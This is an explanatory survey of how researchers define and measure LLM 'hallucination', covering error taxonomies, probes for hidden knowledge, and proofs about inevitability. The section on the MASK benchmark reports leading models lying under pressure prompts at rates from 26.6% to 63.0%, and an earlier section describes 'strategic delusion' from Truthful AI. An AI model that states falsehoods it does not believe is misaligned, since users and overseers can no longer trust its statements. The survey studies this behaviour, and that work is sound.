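| The poet was born in Leeds | input-conflicting | faithfulness: context inconsistency |
| The poet was "York-born" | context-conflicting and fact-conflicting | faithfulness: logical inconsistency; factuality: contradiction |
| The book came out in 1962 | no hallucination | no hallucination |
| The book won a national prize | input-conflicting and fact-conflicting | faithfulness: context inconsistency; factuality: fabrication |

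The two surveys agree about which claims are hallucinations but define "context" differently. Zhang and colleagues use it to mean what the model has already written, so the context error in the table is "York-born". Huang and colleagues use it to mean what the user supplied, so the context errors are Leeds and the prize. Two papers that report a rate of "context" hallucinations may therefore have counted completely different claims.

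Huang and colleagues' main division puts self-contradiction and misreading a document in the same category, while Zhang and colleagues separate them. The equation is harder to place in Zhang and colleagues' scheme because the answer x = 3 conflicts with both the model's previous step, which makes it context-conflicting, and arithmetic, which makes it fact-conflicting.

When the article is wrong, both schemes, read literally, count any plain statement of the birthplace as a hallucination. "Leeds" conflicts with the article and "York" is false, so a model that copies the article as the user asked still produces a factuality hallucination. The model could avoid this by writing "According to the article, the poet was born in York," but most summaries don't attribute every sentence. The taxonomies classify these conflicts but don't include a rule for whether the article or the facts should take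 priority.

### The broad meaning in 2025 and 2026

Later papers continued to use hallucination mainly for factual error. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) defines it as "plausible but factually incorrect or fabricated content". It lists types that include wrong facts, confused dates, ignored instructions, defamation and nonsensical replies. It describes extrinsic hallucinations as inconsistent with "training data or reality", which treats the two as a single standard, although they disagree whenever the training data are wrong.

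Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, describe a model that answers incorrectly and states incorrect "facts" with high confidence. This adds a condition about confidence, but the model's output is still compared with facts about the world.

In *HalluScore*, Alansari and Luqman (2026) built a test based on the broad meaning. They define hallucination as output "not grounded in verified facts or reliable sources" and adopt the division between factuality and faithfulness. Contributors collected 1,500 questions and answers in Arabic and were told to look for common false beliefs, names, numbers, obscure facts and questions that have no answer. The researchers removed unclear questions, tried the rest on several language models and kept the questions that most often produced hallucinations. They then added more questions without trying them on models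 first. The finished test has 827 questions, and people judged the replies of 17 models.

Because Alansari and Luqman chose many of the questions for their difficulty, a model's error rate on this test will probably be higher than in ordinary use. The test also deliberately counts different kinds of failure as hallucinations. A model may repeat a popular myth because it learned the myth, get an obscure date wrong because it never learned the date, or answer an unanswerable question because it did not detect that the question had no answer.

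This definition was popular, but others varied widely. *AI Hallucinations* (2024) collected definitions from dozens of papers. In one from 2023, hallucination is inaccurate output unfaithful to the training data. In another from that year, it is text that is incorrect or unsupported by the input, and in a third, it is convincing but incorrect text. So definitions from the same year variously compared output with the training data, the input and the world.

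### One word for every false answer

The best argument for the broad meaning is that false information harms people whatever its cause. In February 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay damages to a customer because its support chatbot had given him false information. The chatbot had written that customers could claim a bereavement discount up to 90 days after their ticket was issued, but the airline did not grant the discount after booking. The chatbot might have misstated the rule on a policy page, repeated an old rule or made up a new one. The customer lost money whichever it was, and the tribunal didn't have to decide which had happened.

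The broad meaning is also practical, since an outsider can usually check whether an answer is true more easily than whether it agrees with the training data or what the model can retrieve. A regulator or hospital that wants to know how often a product misleads people has good reason to count every false answer.

The case against it is that a single count doesn't tell anyone what to fix. Huang and colleagues trace hallucinations to many causes and give examples of several:

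- A model may repeat a popular mistake from its training data, such as the belief that Edison invented the light bulb.
- It may be out of date, and invent a candidate for an election that took place after its training.
- It may have seen too little about a subject. One model in their examples blames the disease phenylketonuria on the gene for haemoglobin, when the cause is a different gene, PAH.
- It may pick an unlikely word by chance, especially at a high temperature.

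Some errors come from misreading the question. Berberette and colleagues give a mathematical example of hallucination. They asked ChatGPT for two times the derivative of 3x², which is 12x, and it answered 12. They think it misread "two times" as an instruction to differentiate twice. A search engine would do little to prevent this error, though it would fix the out-of-date answer about the election.

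A single hallucination rate combines different kinds of error, so a lower rate may not help every user. Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers in a test. Forty are out of date, 25 misread a document in the prompt, 25 are guesses about obscure facts, and 10 are slips on questions that the model usually gets right. The developer adds a web search that corrects all 40 outdated answers and changes nothing else. It can truthfully say that hallucinations have fallen by 40%, but a law firm that uses the model only to summarise contracts will see no improvement. Liu and colleagues ask what a claim to reduce hallucinations "by 40%" would measure, and whether the gain would carry over to other uses.

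The 2023 taxonomies only partly solve this. Both sort errors by what they conflict with, not by why they occurred, so they would separate the 25 misreadings from the rest but classify the outdated answers, guesses and slips all as fact-conflicting or factuality hallucinations. Huang and colleagues discuss causes at length, but separately. In 2026, Kim and colleagues audited papers on hallucination and found that most still reported one undifferentiated error rate.

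Users and developers may want different things from the word "hallucination". A user deciding whether to trust a product needs the total number of errors, while a developer deciding how to improve it needs to know how many were guesses and how many were slips. Reports could include both figures, but separating guesses from slips requires some evidence beyond the wording of the answer.

### Complaints about the word

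In 2024 Pranav Narayanan Venkit and colleagues published an audit of how language researchers used "hallucination". They examined 103 peer-reviewed papers, found no agreement on the term, and called for explicit definitions. They also surveyed 171 people who worked in language research and AI. Kim and colleagues report that the study found about 40% of respondents preferred the word "fabrication", and that the share of papers explicitly defining "hallucination" had declined steadily since 2021. The word's meanings multiplied over the same period.

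Schmidtova, Calò and colleagues, in *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, surveyed 64 studies from 2019 to 2024 in which people judged outputs by hand, and found that their definitions, terms and methods also varied substantially. Researchers commonly test automatic detectors against human judgements, so a detector that does well by the standard of one study may do badly by the standard of another.

Some critics want to replace the word. Ji and colleagues had defended it by analogy with psychology, where a hallucination is a perception that feels real without an appropriate external stimulus. They argued that hallucinated text similarly seems to be based on some real context and is just as hard to recognise at first glance. Berberette and colleagues object that language models have no consciousness or subjective experience, so they have no perceptions that could be mistaken.

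The same objection led Smith and colleagues to propose "confabulation" in 2023. In medicine, confabulation means producing false memories without intending to deceive. Berberette and colleagues agree that this is a better general term, since it concerns false statements rather than false perceptions. They add more specific terms, such as "source amnesia", which in people means remembering a fact but not where it came from. In their example, a model briefly described detritivores, animals that feed on dead matter, and then cited a nonexistent article as the source.

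In *ChatGPT is Bullshit* (2024), the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater propose the term "bullshit" instead. They take it from Harry Frankfurt, for whom a bullshitter doesn't care what is true, unlike a liar, who cares about the truth and tries to hide it. They argue that language models are "in an important way indifferent to the truth of their outputs," and that this counts as bullshit even without any intention to mislead.

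On this view, true and false answers come from the same process, so critics who call only the false ones "hallucinations" wrongly suggest that something unusual has happened. That is a fair point about a program that picks likely words, but it also means that "bullshit" can't replace "hallucination" as the name of an error, because it applies to correct answers as well. The claim that a model is indifferent to truth is also easier to defend if the model has only learned to continue text than if its developers have rewarded it for answers that a program verified.

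Several of these complaints are about anthropomorphism, the attribution of human qualities to something that isn't human. The computer scientist Mary Shaw called the fashion for the word "appalling", partly because it presents plain errors as quirks. But "confabulation" and "source amnesia" also come from descriptions of human minds, so much the same objection applies to them. Emily Bender and Nanna Inie, who criticised the humanising of AI in a January 2026 article, later suggested "undesirable output" instead. This phrase doesn't imply a mind, but it is much broader, since it would cover an insult or instructions for a weapon even if every word were accurate.

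The usual practical objection to replacing the word is that it is too entrenched. Berberette and colleagues themselves describe it as the dominant term in academia and the media. OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that the term might encourage a mistaken picture of how models learn, but used it anyway. Popularity doesn't make the term a good one, but researchers who avoid it risk losing readers who search for it. A new word also wouldn't settle what a model's output should agree with. "Fabrication", for example, could mean that a statement is false, that the source doesn't support it, or that the model had no basis for it.

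### Two meanings of "confabulation"

"Confabulation" already has conflicting technical meanings. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Sebastian Farquhar, Jannik Kossen, Lorenz Kuhn and Yarin Gal used it for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random draw of words. They excluded answers that are consistently wrong, for example because the model learned a common misconception. They detected confabulations by measuring semantic entropy, which is high when repeated answers to a question differ in meaning.

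Kim and colleagues, again including Gal, call a wrong answer a "confabulation" if no rewording, instruction or sampling setting produces the right answer and the model never expresses uncertainty. If some version of the question does produce the right answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion". They argue that this use of "confabulation" fits the clinical meaning, in which a patient fills a gap left by a missing memory.

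The definitions are not exact opposites, because a model can give a different answer every time and never be right. For example, a user might ask for the poet's birthplace four times, in slightly different wording, and get four different wrong answers, none of them hedged.

| Four answers (correct: Leeds) | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hull, Hull, Hull, Hull | not a confabulation | confabulation |
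| Hull, York, Leeds, Hull | confabulation | semantic illusion |
| Hull, York, Bradford, Derby | confabulation | confabulation |

They agree only on the last row. A program that checks whether answers change between attempts could flag the second and third rows, but it would miss the model that answers Hull every time.

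## The gap between what a model says and what it knows, 2021 to 2025

A model that always answers "Hull" may never have learned that the poet was born in Leeds, or it may have learned this and failed to produce it. To tell these cases apart, researchers had to decide what it means for a model to know something. Some of their vocabulary came from earlier work on honesty.

### Truthfulness and honesty

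Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, defined three properties that an AI system can have:

- Truthful: if the system states something, it is true.
- Honest: if the system states something, the system believes it.
- Undeluded: if the system believes something, it is true.

A system that is honest and undeluded must also be truthful. A system that never says anything and has no beliefs trivially meets all three conditions, so developers also have to aim for a system that answers questions.

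An answer can be honest without being truthful, as when the model that learned "Bradford" from a mistaken biographical note gives that answer. If the same model answers "Leeds" only because the user has just suggested it, the answer is truthful but not honest.

Evans and colleagues thought that standards for AI should start with truthfulness, partly because it was unclear how to ascribe beliefs to an AI system. They also described ways an honest system could mislead people. A company can deceive customers through a spokesperson who believes a statement that other staff know is false. Similarly, if training rewards both honesty and a particular false statement, a system can earn both rewards by coming to believe the statement, which they called "strategic delusion."

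Their proposed standard judged statements against facts about the world, but it still took account of what a system could know. It prohibited only "negligent falsehoods", statements that were unacceptably likely to be false when an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. To judge negligence, an assessor would consider what information the system had and how well AI of the time could understand the subject.

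*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) connects honesty with hallucination by describing honesty training as a way to stop models from giving answers for which they lack "knowledge" or evidence. By that standard, a model fails when it guesses, even if the guess happens to be correct.

### Schulman's argument about training

John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led the development of ChatGPT, applied this idea to training in a lecture at Berkeley on 19 April 2023 (Berkeley News, *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*). According to the technology news site The Decoder, one of the two types of hallucination he described was "pattern completion behavior", in which a model fails to express its uncertainty.

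His argument concerns fine-tuning, the part of post-training in which a developer trains a model on example questions and answers. Suppose one example asks where the poet was born and gives the answer "Leeds". If the model learned this fact in pre-training, the example teaches it to use what it has stored. If it didn't, the example teaches it to guess a plausible town. A trainer who thinks the fact is obscure may make the opposite mistake and write "I don't know", which teaches a model that learned the fact to withhold it.

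So the same training example can be good for one model and bad for another, depending on what each knows. A trainer who can't see what a model knows can't reliably write the right answer for it. Schulman recommended reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and is rewarded according to how good they are. The model can then learn when to abstain without anyone listing what it knows.

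This argument rests on two testable assumptions. One is that training a model on facts it doesn't know encourages false answers. The other is that a model has some internal sign of what it knows, which training can connect to the words "I don't know".

### Fine-tuning on unknown facts

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the first assumption on PaLM 2-S, a Google model that had only been pre-trained. They asked the model each question with ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt. For each set, they recorded the most probable answer and 16 answers sampled at a temperature of 0.5, giving 170 answers per question. They then sorted the facts into four classes.

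| Class | Rule | Share of facts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | the most probable answer is right with all ten prompts | 24% | who founded Science of Mind |
| Maybe known | it is right with some of the prompts | 23% | the capital of Toledo District |
| Weakly known | it is never right, but a random draw sometimes is | 17% | what work Scott McGrew does |
| Unknown | none of the 170 answers is right | 36% | where Benedict is |

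The team fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If training stopped when accuracy on held-out questions peaked, after five to ten passes through the data, the unknown facts did little harm, because the model had learned few of them. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and the harm grew with their share. A simple formula fitted the results well:

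accuracy in % = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the share of the training set that consists of known facts the model has learned to answer, and U is the same share for unknown facts. If half the set is known and half unknown, the formula gives an accuracy of about 40.6% once the model has learned only the known half, and 36.4% once it has learned everything.

Training on one class at a time produced larger differences:

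| Class used for training | All test questions: at peak | All test questions: after 50 passes | Highly known questions: at peak | Highly known questions: after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

The bottom row is the strongest evidence for Schulman's argument. After long training on unknown facts, the model got 44% of the highly known questions wrong, although before the training it had answered them correctly with every prompt. Training made the model less accurate even though all the training answers were true. Accuracy also fell on kinds of questions that were not in the training set.

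Gekhman and colleagues conclude that the model probably learned to give answers that its existing knowledge doesn't support. Storing new facts may instead have damaged old ones. They also replaced the answers to the unknown half of a training set with "I don't know", which largely prevented the decline. This result doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, because a model trained this way has no new facts to store.

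The replacement reduced correct answers as well as wrong ones. The model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, or about 36% of all questions, compared with 43% for the model with ordinary training. It was wrong on about 22% of all questions, compared with 57%. Which model is better depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. The study used a single model and short answers, so its percentages may not carry over to long replies or to other models.

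### Models that predict their own success

Anthropic researchers had already examined the second assumption in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). They studied models with up to 52 billion weights and used two measures. P(True) is the probability a model gives to "True" when it is shown a question and a proposed answer and asked whether the answer is true. P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, estimated before it proposes an answer.

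To train a model to estimate P(IK), the researchers collected 30 of its answers to each trivia question at a temperature of 1. If 20 were right, the question appeared in the training data 20 times labeled "I know" and 10 times labeled "I don't know". The model learned to predict these labels through an extra output added to its network.

They measured discrimination with a score called AUROC. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen question the model can answer gets a higher P(IK) than one it can't, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The largest model scored as follows:

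| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on all four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Writing short programs | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Completing a story | 0.606 | 0.853 |

The model could predict its own success quite well on the kinds of question it had trained on, but only partly on others. Its estimates on new tasks were often poorly calibrated, even when they distinguished well between questions it could and could not answer, and they were mostly too low. P(IK), the model's estimate of the probability that it knew the answer, also rose when the prompt included a relevant document, so it reflected the supplied text as well as the weights.

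Being able to answer correctly is not quite the same as knowing. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example of asking a model for a composite number between 1 and 100. About three quarters of the numbers in that range are composite, so a model that picks a number at random will usually be right.

They also point out that a model might learn which questions are hard for everyone, rather than which ones it can answer itself. To check this, they compared two models of similar ability with different pre-training data. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's. This suggests that the models have some self-knowledge, but the general difficulty of the questions may still account for much of the score.

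### Reading the network with probes

Another approach is to look inside the network instead of relying on its answers. For every token a model processes, each layer computes a list of numbers called a hidden state. Researchers can collect hidden states from many right and wrong answers and train a small classifier, called a probe, to distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones.

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, tested probes on four models and ten datasets and found that it mattered a good deal which token's hidden state the probe read. In the reply "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the signal was strongest at "Hartford", whereas earlier work would usually have read the hidden state at the end. On trivia questions, a probe at the last token of one Mistral model's reply separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC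 of 0.71, compared with 0.85 for a probe at the answer itself and 0.66 for the same model's P(True).

Orgad and colleagues then used the probe to choose among 30 answers the model had given to the same question. This raised accuracy, by 30 to 40 percentage points in some groups of questions. The gains were small where the model was usually right, and large where it gave many different answers or mostly gave a wrong one and only occasionally the right one. They infer that a model can encode which answer is right and still usually produce a wrong one. Because they define hallucination as any error by the model, these errors count as hallucinations about things the model in some sense knows.

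Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, turned this idea into a measure of knowledge. For each question they take every possible pair of one right and one wrong answer, and a scoring method gives each answer a number:

K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher ÷ all pairs

They compute K with external scores, which use only the model's output probabilities, and with an internal score from a probe. A model has hidden knowledge if the internal score gives a clearly higher K than any external score does.

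One of their questions asks which company makes the Volvo B58. This is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. The team counted two answers as right and four as wrong, which gives eight pairs. These are the scores from Google's Gemma 2 9B:

| Answer | Right? | Probability of producing it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
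| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The model would usually answer "BMW", but the probe ranks both right answers above all the wrong ones. The ranking is perfect even though "Volvo" scores only slightly higher than "BMW Group" (0.080 to 0.065), because K does not depend on the size of the gap.

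The full study covered about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, the team drew 1,000 answers from each of three models and added the correct answer if it hadn't come up. K was on average 40% higher with the probe than with the best external score, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% for Gemma. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first though the model had never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

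The 2024 study would have counted these questions as unknown, because it called a fact unknown if 170 answers were all wrong. The weights may still contain some information about such a fact, but using the probe to find it raised accuracy only slightly, from 21.2% when the models gave their most probable answers to 23.7% when the probe chose among the 1,000 draws. Accuracy reached 32.0% only when the researchers added the correct answers missing from the draws.

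### Does a readable fact count as knowledge?

A successful probe shows that the hidden states contain information related to correctness, but not that this information is about the fact in question or that the model uses it.

A probe might, for instance, detect only that a question is hard. Two studies from 2026 compared probes with simpler predictors. In one of them, *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, a probe for correctness was at most about 3 percentage points more accurate than a predictor that used only features of the prompt, and on obscure questions it was 2.5 points less accurate. All these differences were within the normal variation between test runs. The paper argues that a model must encode its decision to refuse a question, because it makes that decision, but need not encode whether its answer is correct, because that also depends on facts outside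 the model.

*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) reports that adding hidden states to signals from the output raised AUROC by at most 0.004 on a task where the output signals alone were already nearly perfect, but by 0.029 and 0.060 for two models on multiple-choice questions.

*Inside-Out* is less open to this objection because it compares answers to the same question, so difficulty is constant across the answers the probe scores. Gekhman and colleagues note that a probe that only classifies answers separately may detect uncertainty, and that a model can represent an answer as wrong without having the right one. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) supports distinguishing comparisons within a question from comparisons across questions. It found that early in a model's reasoning, hidden states added little to a measure of difficulty across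 questions, but still separated right from wrong answers to the same question.

Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) found in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* that models make mistakes on questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. Yet a simple probe could recover the sizes of numbers in both notations with an error of about 2.3% on restricted synthetic text, so the models had encoded the sizes but did not reliably use them to answer.

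### Probes that fail on new material

A probe that detects truth in general should work on new subjects. In 2023 Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark argued that models represent truth consistently across tasks. But Orgad and colleagues found that a probe trained on one dataset usually did better than chance on another, but rarely better than a method that used only the model's output probabilities. Probes did transfer between some tasks that need similar skills, such as different sets of factual questions. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes trained on different tasks had little in common, and concluded that models probably have several incompatible representations of truth.

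Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that probes failed even on negated versions of the statements they had been trained on. This seriously weakens the case for calling the probe's reading a belief, because a person who believes that Paris is the capital of France will normally reject the statement that it isn't.

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, point out that such failures may come from the probe rather than the model, so they trained new probes on the altered statements. They added typos, reordered words in the style of Yoda from *Star Wars*, negated sentences, and translated them into French and Spanish. For one Llama model, probes separated simple true and false statements with an AUROC of at least 0.96 in the original wording. The score fell as the altered wording became less probable under the model. They used this probability to estimate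 how closely the wording resembled the training data. The score fell even when the model had correctly answered questions about the same facts.

Haller and colleagues conclude that the knowledge itself is shallow and tied to particular wordings. That may be too strong, because a badly garbled sentence can stop a model from recognising which fact it is about, even if the model still stores the fact and can use it in ordinary wording. The result still makes it hard to infer from one successful probe that a model knows a fact in general.

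### Can a model have beliefs?

Evans and colleagues had suggested two conditions for ascribing beliefs to an AI system. The beliefs should predict what the system does where it acts competently, and correspond naturally to the computations that cause its behaviour. Hidden knowledge does not easily meet the first condition. If Gemma believed that Volvo Buses makes the B58, we would expect it to give that answer at least occasionally.

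One reply is that people also fail to produce things they know. Gekhman and colleagues compare hidden knowledge to having a word on the tip of one's tongue, when a person can't recall the word but would recognise it. The comparison is limited because a person in that state usually notices it, whereas with a model an outside classifier recognises the answer. Gekhman and colleagues also cite experiments in which researchers altered a model's hidden states and it then correctly answered questions it had previously got wrong. This is better evidence than a probe alone because it indicates that the altered states affect the answer.

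A probe for factual recall can provide evidence about factual recall even if it fails on arithmetic. The failure of probes to transfer between tasks is strong evidence against a single truth signal for all tasks, but weaker evidence against a model's knowledge of particular facts.

Others define belief by behaviour. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) count an answer as a model's belief if the model gives it without pressure to lie and stays consistent across related questions. They acknowledge that researchers still dispute whether models believe things in the human sense. To support their approach, they cite evidence that models maintain internal representations of a game board, space and time, and that models use the facts they have encoded across different prompts. They also found that larger models passed the consistency checks more often.

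### Measuring honesty apart from accuracy

MASK, short for Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge, uses this definition to measure lying. It has 1,500 examples, each built around a claim with a known answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. The test has three steps:

1. Give the model a pressure prompt, which describes a situation where a false statement would serve some goal, and record its statement.
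2. Ask about the same claim three times in neutral terms, with two further related questions if the claim is a yes-or-no one. If the answers agree, record them as the model's belief. Otherwise record "no belief".
3. Compare the statement with the belief to measure honesty, and the belief with the facts to measure accuracy.

The poet's birthplace, Leeds, shows how the two measures differ:

| Neutral answer | Answer under pressure | Accuracy | Honesty |
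|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds | Leeds | accurate | honest |
| Leeds | York | accurate | lie |
| Hull | Hull | inaccurate | honest |
| Hull | Leeds | inaccurate | lie |

If "hallucination" means any false answer, the second and third rows both contain one. In MASK, Ren and colleagues separate the two by explicitly distinguishing lies from hallucinations. More knowledge might correct the answer in the third row but would not correct the one in the second. The last row counts as a lie even though the statement is true, because it contradicts what the model says in neutral conditions.

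Ren and colleagues tested 30 models that were current in early 2025. Among the leading ones, the share of examples with a lie ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Models trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). The scoring may explain part of the drop in honesty, because a model without a consistent belief can't lie by this definition, and smaller models more often lacked one.

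The test also doesn't check separately whether a model intends to deceive. Ren and colleagues built that intention into the situations. In some, the model is asked to produce disinformation or continue a draft that contains falsehoods, as a table in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) shows. A critic could say that a model that complies is following instructions rather than lying. Ren and colleagues can reply with a follow-up test, in which they removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o about its earlier statements. Its reports of whether it had lied matched their labels in 83.6% of cases.

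MASK and *Inside-Out* would treat the Volvo question differently. If Gemma always gave its most probable answer, it would say "BMW" each time. A test like MASK would record BMW as the model's belief and treat the answer as an honest mistake. *Inside-Out* credits the same model with knowing that the answer is Volvo Buses. If hallucination is defined by what a model knows, the classification of this error depends on whether knowledge means what a probe can rank or what the model consistently says.

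## Whether hallucination is inevitable depends on the definition, 2024 to 2025

Several researchers have tried to prove mathematically that language models must hallucinate. One paper concludes that nobody can eliminate hallucination, while another points out that a model that never hallucinates would be easy to build. Much of this apparent conflict comes from the papers' different definitions of hallucination.

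### An answer key that no model matches

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, avoided the problem of defining truth in the real world by inventing a "formal world" in which every possible question has exactly one correct answer, given by a function f. This function is computable, which means that some program could work out each answer in a finite time. A model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it disagrees with f on at least one of the infinitely many questions.

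Their proof uses diagonalisation, a method that Georg Cantor used in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others:

1. List the models, counting each stage of a model's training as a separate model.
2. List all possible questions, and write every model's answer to every question in a table.
3. Write an answer key. For question 0, choose an answer that differs from model 0's. For question 1, choose one that differs from model 1's, and so on.

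Here is a small invented example in which all the answers are numbers:

| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **4** | 7 | 1 |
| Model 1 | 4 | **2** | 1 |
| Model 2 | 9 | 2 | **5** |
| Key A | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| Key B | 5 | 8 | 6 |

Key A adds 1 to each number on the diagonal, so every model gets at least one question wrong. Key B produces more errors. Its answer to question 2, for example, is 1 more than the largest answer from models 0, 1 and 2, so it differs from all three. Model 0 is then wrong on every question, model 1 is wrong from question 1 onwards, and so on. If the list of questions never ends, each model is wrong infinitely often.

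The same argument works for a list of just one model, so every computable model fails to match some key. Xu and colleagues conclude that nobody can eliminate hallucination, even by having the model reason step by step.

The proof resembles an exam in which the examiner writes the answer key after reading the student's answers. It shows that a key exists on which the model fails, but not that the facts of our world form such a key. It therefore implies nothing about whether a model will get a particular poet's birthplace wrong, or how often it will make such mistakes. Xu and colleagues say that their work offers little insight into probabilities, and that the theorem for single models doesn't apply if a model gets information about f from a database or any other source besides training examples.

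They do give some concrete tasks that would defeat current models, such as listing every string of n characters that uses only two different characters. There are over a million such strings when n is 20, and the number doubles with each extra character, so the list eventually becomes too long for any model whose computing time grows more slowly. That limit is real, but many people would call it a lack of computing power rather than hallucination.

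Cossio nevertheless treats the theorem as a reason to try to reduce and manage hallucination instead of eliminating it. That may be a sensible aim, but the theorem doesn't determine the error rate, so it is weak support for that aim.

### Infinitely many errors can still be rare

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the diagonal argument and prove a stronger version, in which every computable model gets infinitely many questions wrong against the same answer key. They object that the number of questions a model gets wrong matters less than how often people ask those questions.

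Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that is right on the first 20 questions and wrong on all the others makes infinitely many errors. But users see an error only about once in a million questions, because the questions it gets wrong have a combined probability of 1/2²⁰.

Suzuki and colleagues prove that, with enough good training data, a suitable training method can make the probability of hallucination as small as anyone likes, whatever the answer key. Their method memorises the training questions and their answers, repeats the stored answer when a question comes up again, and otherwise returns an empty string. Very long questions are rare, and there are only finitely many short ones, so a large enough training set will probably contain nearly everything that users ask.

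Suzuki and colleagues present the memoriser only as a tool for the proof, not as a design for a chatbot. The proof requires error-free training answers and training questions that follow the same distribution as users' questions. The amount of data it needs also grows exponentially with the length of the questions. They conclude that when hallucinations cause trouble in practice, the cause is the data or the algorithm, not the limit that diagonalisation reveals.

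### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, derived a hallucination rate for arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from a rule, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday. They assumed a model that generates text without a prompt and was trained on data with no errors.

The model must also be calibrated, in a sense adapted to text. On average, statements that it produces with a given probability must appear in real text with about the same probability. Pre-training encourages this because it trains the model to predict text accurately.

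The argument then runs as follows:

1. Some of the facts in future text will be new. A method developed by Alan Turing and I. J. Good estimates their share from the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training documents.
2. A calibrated model must give about that much probability to statements it hasn't seen.
3. It can't tell which unseen statements are true, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones. Most of this probability therefore goes to false statements.

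For n training documents, and under an assumption that no unseen fact is much more likely than the others, their simplest result holds with a probability of at least 99%:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts ÷ number of possible false statements) − 7/√n

In a hypothetical set of a million posts about lunches, 500,000 facts appear exactly once. Miscalibration is 5%, and there are a million possible false statements for every true one. The hallucination rate is then at least 50% − 5% − 0.03% − 0.7%, or about 44%. If miscalibration were 50% instead, this lower bound would be negative and would no longer rule out a model that never hallucinates.

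Kalai and Vempala warn readers not to conclude that hallucination is inevitable, because post-training can reduce it by making the model less calibrated. Their argument also doesn't explain why models invent references to books and articles. Most publications are mentioned in many places, such as their authors' web pages, so few should appear only once in the training data. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited model capacity may be one cause of these errors.

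The argument also does not apply to hallucination in the older sense, output unsupported by a supplied text. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason why such errors must occur, because a system that can check its output against the text can discard any unsupported output.

*Innovation* (2026) explains that a "fact" in this result is anything that the source of the training documents could contain, and that the framework has no separate notion of truth. If that source is Wikipedia, a true statement that appears nowhere in Wikipedia counts as a hallucination.

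### From writing answers to judging them

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues extended this work to models that receive prompts and can say "I don't know". They define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods and treat "I don't know" as a valid response. In one example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates.

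They show that producing valid text is at least as hard, in a precise sense, as judging whether text is valid. Imagine a quiz in which half the statements come from error-free training data and half are errors chosen at random. A language model can take this quiz if we count a statement as "judged valid" whenever the model's probability of producing it is above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that:

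error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in the quiz − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements. δ measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model assigns to the statements it classifies as valid and those statements' share of the training data.

To see where the formula comes from, consider the two mistakes a judge can make:

- **It accepts an error.** Each error makes up only 1/(2E) of the quiz. But the model accepts it only if it would write it with a probability above 1/E, which is at least twice as much.
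- **It rejects a valid statement.** Such statements occur in the training data, so a calibrated model must give about the same total probability to everything it rejects. The valid statements among these can take up at most V/E of that probability, and the rest goes to errors.

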